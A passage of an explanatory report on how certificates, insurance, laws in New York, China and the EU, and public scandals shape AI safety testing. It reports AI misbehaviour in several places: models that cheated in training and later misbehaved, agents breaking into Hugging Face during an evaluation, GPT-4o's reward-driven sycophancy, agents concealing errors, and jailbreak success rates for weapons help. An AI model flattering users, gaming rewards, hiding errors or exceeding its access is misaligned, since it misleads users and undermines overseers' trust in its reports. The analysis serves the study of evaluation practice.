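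The tasks are mundane, but the results may matter to a buyer worried about severe failures. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that the same tendency matters more when the stakes are higher. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. A low score still does not prove safety in high-stakes settings.

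Gray Swan also tests protection against mass harm by estimating, for 54 models, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and 69% with Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a person learns from each refusal and a developer may close the account. These tests measure how well the safeguards hold, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much the help would benefit an attacker.

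### AIUC-1

Another certificate, AIUC-1, combines an audit of procedures with tests of the agent. The start-up that owns it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), links it to insurance for AI agents. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the certificate is the commercial initiative of one small company, unlike the ISO standards, which national standards bodies agree on together.

AIUC-1 covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. BSI, the British standards organisation, audits vendors' governance, policies and operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The other part of the assessment is adversarial testing, with thousands of simulated attacks, according to Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1*, with an AIUC co-founder and an auditor.

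This gives a vendor a reason to run many of the tests that the older certificates leave optional. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide for customer-service teams, points out that their AI agents may read customer data, follow business policies and call software tools. A good set of test attacks could show an airline whether its chatbot leaks bookings or grants refunds to anyone who claims to be a manager.

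AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which helps it keep up with new attacks. A buyer should still ask which model the agent used in its last test.

The scheme covers some forms of misalignment. arc42 summarises the safety area as preventing unintended and harmful actions, which would include an agent exceeding its refund limit. Simulated attacks are less suited to finding failures that happen without an attacker, such as the permit software falsely recording a fire-safety check.

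Misuse for mass harm would belong under "society", which arc42 describes only as alignment with broader norms, ethics and regulation. A buyer worried about biological weapons should ask for the list of tests. The certificate could include a safeguard test like Gray Swan's but could not replace the model developer's own dangerous-capability evaluation.

Even thousands of tests can miss a rare failure. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 5,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 5% chance of catching it. At a company that handles a million conversations a year, the agent would make that mistake about ten times a year. Attacks designed to provoke the mistake would improve the odds of catching it, but only if the testers had thought of the right ones.

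### Whether insurers will care about catastrophes

AIUC is betting that insurance will make companies take AI safety seriously, as it did with earlier dangers. Fortune (2025) gives three examples: Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurance company after devastating house fires, the testing organisation UL emerged from the insurance industry, and car insurers developed crash-test standards. An insurer pays when something goes wrong, so it wants to know the real risk. The Zeno.FM podcast makes the same case for AIUC's tests, arguing that the insurance behind them gives the tester a financial stake in the results.

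How much AIUC loses when a certified agent causes a claim depends on the contract. AIUC gains when a vendor passes and buys a policy, and the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share risks. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC has less reason to be strict, although the insurers would presumably stop working with a tester whose certified agents kept causing claims.

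The historical examples mostly involve frequent losses. Insurers saw enough house fires and car crashes to learn which precautions worked. AI agents will probably generate similar records of wrong refunds, leaked data and deleted files, and insurers could then charge less for agents that do well in tests. That would also give companies a financial reason to run some misalignment evaluations, because an agent that exceeds its authority costs its owner money.

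The incentive is weak for rare and severe failures even if the insurer excludes nothing, because every policy has a limit and the insurer pays nothing for damage above it. If a failure has probability p per year and causes damage L, and the policy limit is M, the insurer expects to pay p times the smaller of L and M each year. The table uses invented figures and a limit of $10 million.

| Failure | Chance per year | Damage | Expected damage | Insurer's expected payout |
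|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Serious help with a mass attack | 0.1% | $5 billion | $5 million | $10,000 |

A test that halved the chance of a leak would save the insurer $50,000 a year. A test that halved the chance of the attack would save the insurer $5,000, although it would spare the public an expected $2.5 million. An insurer that considered only its own savings would ask for the leak test first and might not ask for the attack test at all.

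Insurers also have a good reason to exclude such events. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1% chance of a $10 million loss, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single fault would hit them together, the insurer faces a 1% chance of 1,000 claims, or $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but the shared fault could bankrupt the insurer. Ordinary property policies have long excluded war and nuclear accidents for similar reasons, and AI policies will probably exclude mass-casualty attacks too.

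An exclusion might still get a buyer's attention, because it leaves the buyer with the risk. This works for losses the buyer could survive, but a company with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether an attack causes $100 million of damage or $5 billion.

Insuring the airline would put pressure on the wrong company, since only the model's developer can test properly for dangerous capabilities. A government could instead require frontier developers to carry insurance with a very high limit. US law does something similar for nuclear reactors, whose operators must buy special cover and share the cost of any accident that exceeds it. Insurers of AI developers would then have a strong reason to read dangerous-capability evaluations, though they would have to set a price without any record of past claims.

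## Laws that prescribe a test: New York City and China

A government can require a vendor to run a test and specify how to run it, whereas certification bodies and insurers can only encourage testing. New York City has done this for software that screens job applicants, and China for chatbots and other services that generate content. Both governments chose mainly content and fairness tests, so these cases may show what happens to other testing when the law requires one kind.

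### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores CVs or video interviews. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

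The main result of the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest share for any group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

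A ratio of 0.70 is below 0.8, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.70 and keep using the tool. With so few applicants, the gap could also be due to chance. A tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, roughly one time in ten.

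Many tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss bias near the top. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, women get interviews at one ninth of the men's rate.

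Employers that use the same tool may share an audit of their combined records, which can hide a problem at one of them. The employer that selected 40 men and 28 women might share an audit with a larger one that selected 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women. Together they selected 40% of the men and 38.8% of the women, so the published ratio would be 0.97.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls the audit a "disparate impact" study because it measures only that kind of bias, and only by race and gender. The audit leaves out age and disability, although federal law prohibits discrimination on both grounds. A video-interview tool could mark down everyone who stammers without affecting the ratio. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 if enough people applied, but it would be useless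 to the employer and unfair to the best candidates.

Auditors may examine more than the law requires, but the law gives them little reason to. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their company, Eticas, adapted its broader bias-auditing method into software that meets the law's specific requirements. One problem they report is the range of groups the law covers. Companies can evidently build products around a legal minimum. The software could also make other fairness tests easier, since an auditor who already has the hiring records and calculates ratios by sex could add age with little extra work. Disability would be harder, because employers seldom record it and any one disability affects few applicants.

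### Employers decide whether the law applies

Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that 19 did so in the law's first six months. Among 267 employers, Wright and colleagues found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. As of early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

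A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the city council narrowed its proposal to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and that employers have broad discretion to decide whether theirs do. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to the score and a recruiter's rating could consider itself exempt, even if applicants with low scores almost never get an interview.

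This discretion affects which tools employers test. An employer that suspects its tool is biased has the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, or to commission an audit and keep it private. Most audits that Wright and colleagues found showed ratios above the 0.8 threshold, although other research suggested that many hiring tools fall below it. They inferred that employers were more likely to publish favourable audits. They also thought lawyers might advise a company that breaking Local Law 144 was less risky than publishing results that could support a discrimination lawsuit. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

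Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools altogether. Doing so removes any bias the software introduced, but the law does not require an audit of the recruiters who replace it.

The city did little to challenge employers' decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the reviewers judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance.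 The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a newsletter from DiNapoli's office that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know an employer is using it.

The department has agreed to adopt most of DiNapoli's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not extend them to age, disability or job performance.

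Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Its discrimination law also covers age and disability, so employers there have a legal reason to look for bias that New York's audit omits, but they have to work out for themselves how to test for it.

New York's experience provides little evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities, because an employer screening CVs would not run them whether or not the law existed. China's rules are more informative because they apply to companies that build general-purpose models.

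### How the Chinese test works

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must register, or "file", services that could influence public opinion. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, specified the accompanying safety assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but the standard supports the filing process, so developers have a strong reason to follow it.

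The developer first writes at least 2,000 test questions that could provoke harmful or illegal answers. The questions must cover 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism or obscenity | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
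| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy or health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The developer can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes, and must update the question bank at least once a month.

Testers then pick at least 1,000 of the questions at random, put them to the model and read the answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The testers also check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions with software that looks for keywords or classifies text, and the model must again reach 90%. They assess the model's own output, before any outside filter changes it.

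A separate test covers refusals. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

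The standard also covers training data. For each type of data, such as text or images, testers review at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The developer must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

### What a 90% pass rate can hide

Suppose a developer writes 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 20 on each of nine risks, including privacy, trade secrets and danger to people's health. Its model answers all 180 of these questions unacceptably and all the others acceptably. The model's pass rate over the whole bank is 91%, and it would pass in about 19 out of 20 random samples of 1,000 questions. A regulator who saw only the overall pass rate would not know that the model had failed every question about privacy.

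A failure this complete would be harder to hide if it involved political content or discrimination. The authorities care most about these 17 risks and have set the most demanding test for them. Each needs at least 50 questions and must also appear in the refusal test, which has a stricter 95% threshold. The other 14 risks need not appear in the refusal test.

The pass rate also does not account for severity. An insult to accountants and dangerous advice to a suicidal user each count as one failure. Because developers write their own questions, a company that scores 95% may have asked easier questions than one that scores 91%.

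A minimum pass rate for each risk would help, but 20 questions are too few to establish much. A model that answered all 20 acceptably could still have a true failure rate as high as 14% on similar questions, at the 95% confidence level.

### Deception, self-replication and weapons

In chapter 4, a general chapter of the 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on risks such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But companies had to assess themselves only against chapters 5 to 8, so they could meet every requirement in the assessment without testing for any of these dangers.

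The 2025 standard does not mention deception, self-replication or weapons. The closest risks on its list are promoting terrorism and endangering someone's physical or mental health. A careful developer could include questions about nerve agents under either, but the model would pass by refusing to answer, so this would not be a dangerous-capability evaluation. The gap is serious because many Chinese developers release their models' weights, as Cohere does, and users can then remove the refusals.

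TC260 has addressed some of these dangers elsewhere, in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which covers loss of control and the abuse of open models. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the framework is not binding, though it could preview later standards.

### Whether content rules displaced other tests

Chinese developers lagged on dangerous-capability evaluations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that they acknowledged such tests but had not yet adopted them systematically. Some Chinese companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, which led Microsoft and Cohere to write their frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it added that compliance was patchy worldwide.

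DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, does not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing its V3.2 model, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. But DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, which calls for a new in-house assessment after important updates, so it may well have run the content tests without publishing the results.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin concluded that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as an obligation to comply with rules rather than as a research priority of their own. Regulators focused mainly on politically sensitive content and paid much less attention to biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control was largely absent from developers' priorities, and developers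 already found the existing rules burdensome.

The content rules may be crowding out other tests, or these companies may never have had a reason to run them. Knowing how much work the rules take, and whether the people doing it could have done something else, would help distinguish these explanations.

The prescribed tests take little time. At two minutes per answer, a tester would need about 33 hours to read 1,000 answers and another 20 for the 600 refusal questions. The continuing work is heavier and could occupy most of a small safety team, because someone has to review every item of safety training data, update the keywords each week and monitor the service. But someone who can judge whether an answer insults a national hero usually can't judge whether a laboratory protocol would produce a dangerous virus, so g in the multitask model is probably close to zero for these two kinds of test,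 except where they compete for the same budget.

Several other explanations seem at least as plausible:

- Chinese developers have had less legal reason to run dangerous-capability evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) observes that five American developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.
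- Their models were weaker, so there was less danger to find.
- They have less computing power. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave companies with fewer resources for testing. They also wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had an interest in this argument, but it could still be true.
- They may consider catastrophic risks unlikely or too distant to matter.

Cohere's case supports these alternatives, since it left out catastrophic thresholds without any pressure from China's content rules.

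The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is better evidence. Its developer, Z.ai, said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and worked with vetted security partners on the evaluation.

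Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, helped draft the 2024 content requirements. When it tested GLM-5.3, the successor to those requirements was still in force and Chinese companies still had limited access to advanced chips. The main change was that the model was much more dangerous than earlier ones. This suggests that the content rules had not made such tests impractical, and that part of the earlier gap came from weaker models.

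However, this is only one release and one kind of danger. Z.ai's work on cybersecurity doesn't show that it would test as thoroughly for biological risks, because a high score on a hacking benchmark also helps market a model to security companies. Few customers would choose a model for its high score on a biological weapons test.

### Outside evaluators and new standards

Other Chinese organisations have been doing some of the missing tests. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, monitors models from 15 leading developers worldwide for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to its *AI Safety in China*. In August it reported that several models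 had crossed a key risk threshold.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds its own models, has published the results of its own evaluations and a strategy for reducing frontier risks. Triolo reports that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, used the Shanghai conference to present a system that tests models' abilities, safety, behaviour as agents and use of tools throughout development. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve those models.

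The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, assessed AI safety in 2025. It has launched its first assessments of 2026 and invited Chinese companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Developers that expect a bad result can presumably decline, so the assessments probably put little pressure on the companies that most need assessing.

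This could change, because some of the same people now influence the official standards. Zhou Bowen chairs a TC260 working group on AI safety and called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. TC260 made agent safety a priority for 2026 and later proposed eight new standards, including one on testing agents, as the newsletter describes in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A test of whether an agent exceeds its permissions would cover some forms of misalignment.

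*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* examines how the government could extend its existing requirements for generative AI to make dangerous-capability evaluations compulsory. The administrative part would be fairly easy. Under the 2024 requirements, a company that assessed itself already had to submit a report signed by senior managers, and regulators could add a section on weapons or cyberattacks. The content rules would then have created a procedure that the government could reuse for these other tests, although companies would still have to find biologists to run them.

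China's leaders have also begun to talk about graver risks. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, President Xi Jinping's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI came in July 2026. *Forum* cautioned that the remark did not clearly mean China's leaders shared the international safety community's concern about misalignment.

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced plans for safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Wang also promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, which China does not yet have at the national level (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The government will push companies to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities, according to journalist Zhou Yifei's article on AI and employment, *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026).

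Wang named no test and gave no date for the standards. The harms Wang mentioned included job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence on chatbots, but not weapons or loss of control. Standards for the whole life cycle could therefore mean more content tests at more stages of development. They would affect dangerous-capability testing much more if they required an evaluation before a company releases a model's weights, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

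## Public failures that changed the tests: Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok

Companies also change their tests when no law requires it, often because of a public failure. After users complained about how the chatbots behaved, Google paused part of Gemini in February 2024 and OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Both promised to test differently. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), caused at least two scandals, and the European Union passed a ban after the second.

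### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024 Google added a feature to Gemini for creating pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) recounts that within three weeks users were angry about its pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and about its apparent refusal to draw white people. The pictures went viral, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from creating images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

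The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to avoid "traps" from earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted requests for pictures of football players to produce a range of people. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Over time the model also became so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

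By this account, tuning to avoid one kind of embarrassment helped produce another. But Google also had reasons beyond publicity to want variety in its images. A generator that draws every doctor as a white man serves many users badly, and a company that cared only about harm might also want to correct it.

Raghavan described what Google had tuned for but did not name the tests it ran before launch. A test that measured only variety could have missed the problem. If a tester requests 100 pictures of "a doctor" or "someone walking a dog" and counts how often the people vary, a model that adds variety to every picture gets a perfect score. To catch the error, the tester also needs requests where history determines who should appear, such as "a German soldier in 1943", or where the user does, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog". China's refusal test similarly includes questions that the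 model should answer as well as ones it should refuse.

Scott Alexander had described the general problem 14 months earlier on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Alexander guessed that the raters wanted answers to be helpful, true and inoffensive. When these aims conflicted, ChatGPT sometimes gave an inoffensive but false answer, for instance about whether men are taller than women on average. He warned that careless training against one kind of bad answer would push the model towards another.

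Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Gemini could draw people again. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", according to Michigan Public (2024). Neither promise specifies a test, so outsiders can't tell from them whether Google began checking for excessive tuning.

### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI has been much more open about its tests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model agreed with users and flattered them far too much.

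OpenAI had run several kinds of test. Its offline evaluations used fixed sets of tasks to measure mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users, but also covered answers to people who asked about suicide or health. Experienced staff also did "vibe checks", talking to the model to get a sense of its behaviour. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

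None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's published model principles discouraged it. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off". OpenAI considered delaying the update because of these impressions but chose to launch. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the trial over the testers.

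OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon complained that the model was fawning, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. The model could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

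The user trial was badly suited to catching this failure. If the chatbot calls a user's hopeless business plan brilliant, the user may well click "thumbs up", which the trial counts as a success. OpenAI had also added these clicks to the rewards it used in training. The trial therefore partly measured how well the model had learned to please people, and a flattering model would be expected to score high.

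OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If clicks have a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are:

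honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Flattery scores higher than honesty once w, the total weight on rewards that favour agreeable answers, exceeds one third. A change that gives clicks a weight of 0.2 passes its test because honesty still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change might add another reward that favours agreeable answers just as much, also with a weight of 0.2, and it too would pass if engineers tested it alone. With both changes, the main reward's weight falls to 0.6, and flattery scores higher by 0.72 to 0.68. Only a sycophancy test of the combined model would reveal this.

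On 2 May OpenAI announced it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback.

GPT-4o's sycophancy was a form of misalignment, because the model was pursuing approval in ways its developer did not intend. Public embarrassment therefore led OpenAI to commit to at least one misalignment evaluation. The commitment also covered deception, although the complaints had not been about that. Here, protecting the brand and testing for misalignment seem to complement each other, because once somebody has to approve a model's behaviour before every launch, reviewing deception as well takes less additional work.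 But OpenAI made the commitment a week after the incident, and a promise to block launches requires no sacrifice until a model fails.

### Which failures become embarrassing

Users could see that something was wrong with Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and GPT-4o's flattery, they knew which company was responsible, and they could prove it with a screenshot. Many serious failures lack at least one of these features. A rejected loan applicant can't see that a model approves other groups more often. When an agent hides an error, its user sees a report that looks fine. Somebody who gets real help with a weapon from a model has good reason not to report it.

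Differences in how easily failures become public can matter more than how often they happen. Suppose an image generator produces ten absurd pictures in a month, and each user who gets one has a 20% chance of posting it. The chance that at least one becomes public is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Suppose also that an office agent conceals 10,000 errors that month, each with a one in 100,000 chance of coming to light. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. A manager who worries only about publicity would test the image generator first, although the agent fails a thousand times as often and probably does more damage.

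Fear of bad publicity can lead a company to test before anything goes wrong. Google, for example, had tuned Gemini to avoid known problems with earlier image generators. But companies learn most clearly which failures are embarrassing after one becomes public, and early fairness testing often began after such a failure. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a cycle in which a company trains its chatbot never to be offensive, journalists trick it into saying something racist, and the company withdraws it or pledges to do better. Alexander suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public partly so that users would find such tricks for free. He thought this approach might work for several generations of products, but not once a single failure could be disastrous.

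The cycle can also take up a lot of work. Alexander cites Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that tried to train a story-writing model to leave out violence. It needed about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate. If each further halving took another 6,000, reducing the rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million would take about 60,000 examples. With 500 million users sending one message a week, the model would still fail 500 times a week, and any of those failures could end up in a newspaper. A company that wants no embarrassing screenshots will always have more content tests to run, so brand risk could crowd out other work even at a company with a large safety team. A company concerned with harm would have more reason to stop when the remaining failures were rare and mild.

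### Grok's two scandals

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages under its own name on the social network X and praised Hitler, and people copied the posts widely. xAI removed posts, apologised and blamed an update to the bot's code rather than the underlying model. About six months later Grok made news again for creating sexualised images of real people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the reaction as "global outrage".

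xAI may have learned from the first scandal and still had the second, because antisemitic posts and sexualised pictures are different kinds of failure, and a company could test thoroughly for one while ignoring the other. We would expect this kind of sequence if companies mostly test for whatever embarrassed them last.

Still, xAI had been warned by others' experience. Almost two years earlier, Raghavan had listed sexually explicit images and depictions of real people among the known problems. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that non-consensual pornography makes up as much as 95% of deepfakes online, and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. If xAI did not test for such images, the fear of another scandal had not led it to check for a well-known danger. If it did test and released the feature anyway, it presumably thought it could bear the consequences.

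Embarrassment might put less pressure on xAI than it did on OpenAI. The users who complained about flattery were ChatGPT's customers, and they could leave. A person who asks Grok to undress a colleague gets what they wanted, while the colleague may never have been a customer. xAI had also promoted Grok as a chatbot that answers questions others refuse, so strict filters might drive customers away too.

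xAI did restrict the feature in January 2026, but regulators in several countries were already intervening by then, so it is hard to separate the effect of the bad publicity from that of the legal threat.

Publicity has even less effect on the many small apps built to make such images. Their owners can change names to avoid bad press, and a news story about what an app does may bring in customers. A law can reach some companies that have no reputation to protect.

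### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, before the scandal over Grok's images. The package, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, was meant to simplify the Act for companies. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament called for it to include a new ban on "nudifier" systems, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced a political agreement with the member states on 7 May. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

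Given the timing, Grok was probably one reason the package included the ban, but not the only one. In the recitals, the explanatory part of the law, legislators refer to the spread of nudification apps in general. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work, said that victims had been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image. Kitson quotes him as saying that the ban was "stopping it at source".

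The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits two kinds of product. One is a system whose purpose is to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The other is a general product, such as a chatbot with an image tool, if two conditions hold:

- users can get such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical changes to the system;
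- the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A provider that breaks the rule can face the Act's highest fines.

Unlike New York City and China, the EU does not prescribe a test here. But a company can hardly know whether its image tool reproducibly produces these pictures unless somebody tries to make it do so. According to the recitals, adequate safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways around them, so the company needs evidence from attacks as well as from ordinary requests. It also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, since a filter that stops 99% of attempts still lets 10,000 pictures through if users make a million attempts.

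Testing whether a model will generate child sexual abuse material is also legally difficult, because a successful test produces material that is normally illegal. Legislators addressed this in a recital, where they listed red-teaming to check compliance as one of the legitimate uses that the ban should not prevent if national law provides such a defence. The law may therefore remove an obstacle to testing as well as give companies a reason to test.

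A company that tests only for compliance would still miss some harmful images. The ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. If a user has an AI system edit a classmate's photograph to show her in ordinary swimwear, the image might humiliate her badly, but the ban doesn't cover it unless it shows explicit activity. A tester concerned with harm would include such requests, and one concerned with the brand might too.

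The ban is also harder to apply to models that people can download. During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German civil-society organisation, argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their models. The final text partly addresses this by excluding outcomes that require significant technical modification. A recital also allows a system's method of release to be considered when judging how a provider should correct misuse. What counts as reasonable is still unsettled. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

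Like China's content tests, these tests probably take little time from evaluations of biological or cyber abilities. They may even help companies test their safeguards against weapons requests, since staff who have learned how determined users get past an image filter could use some of the same tricks.

### Christiano's case for keeping alignment separate

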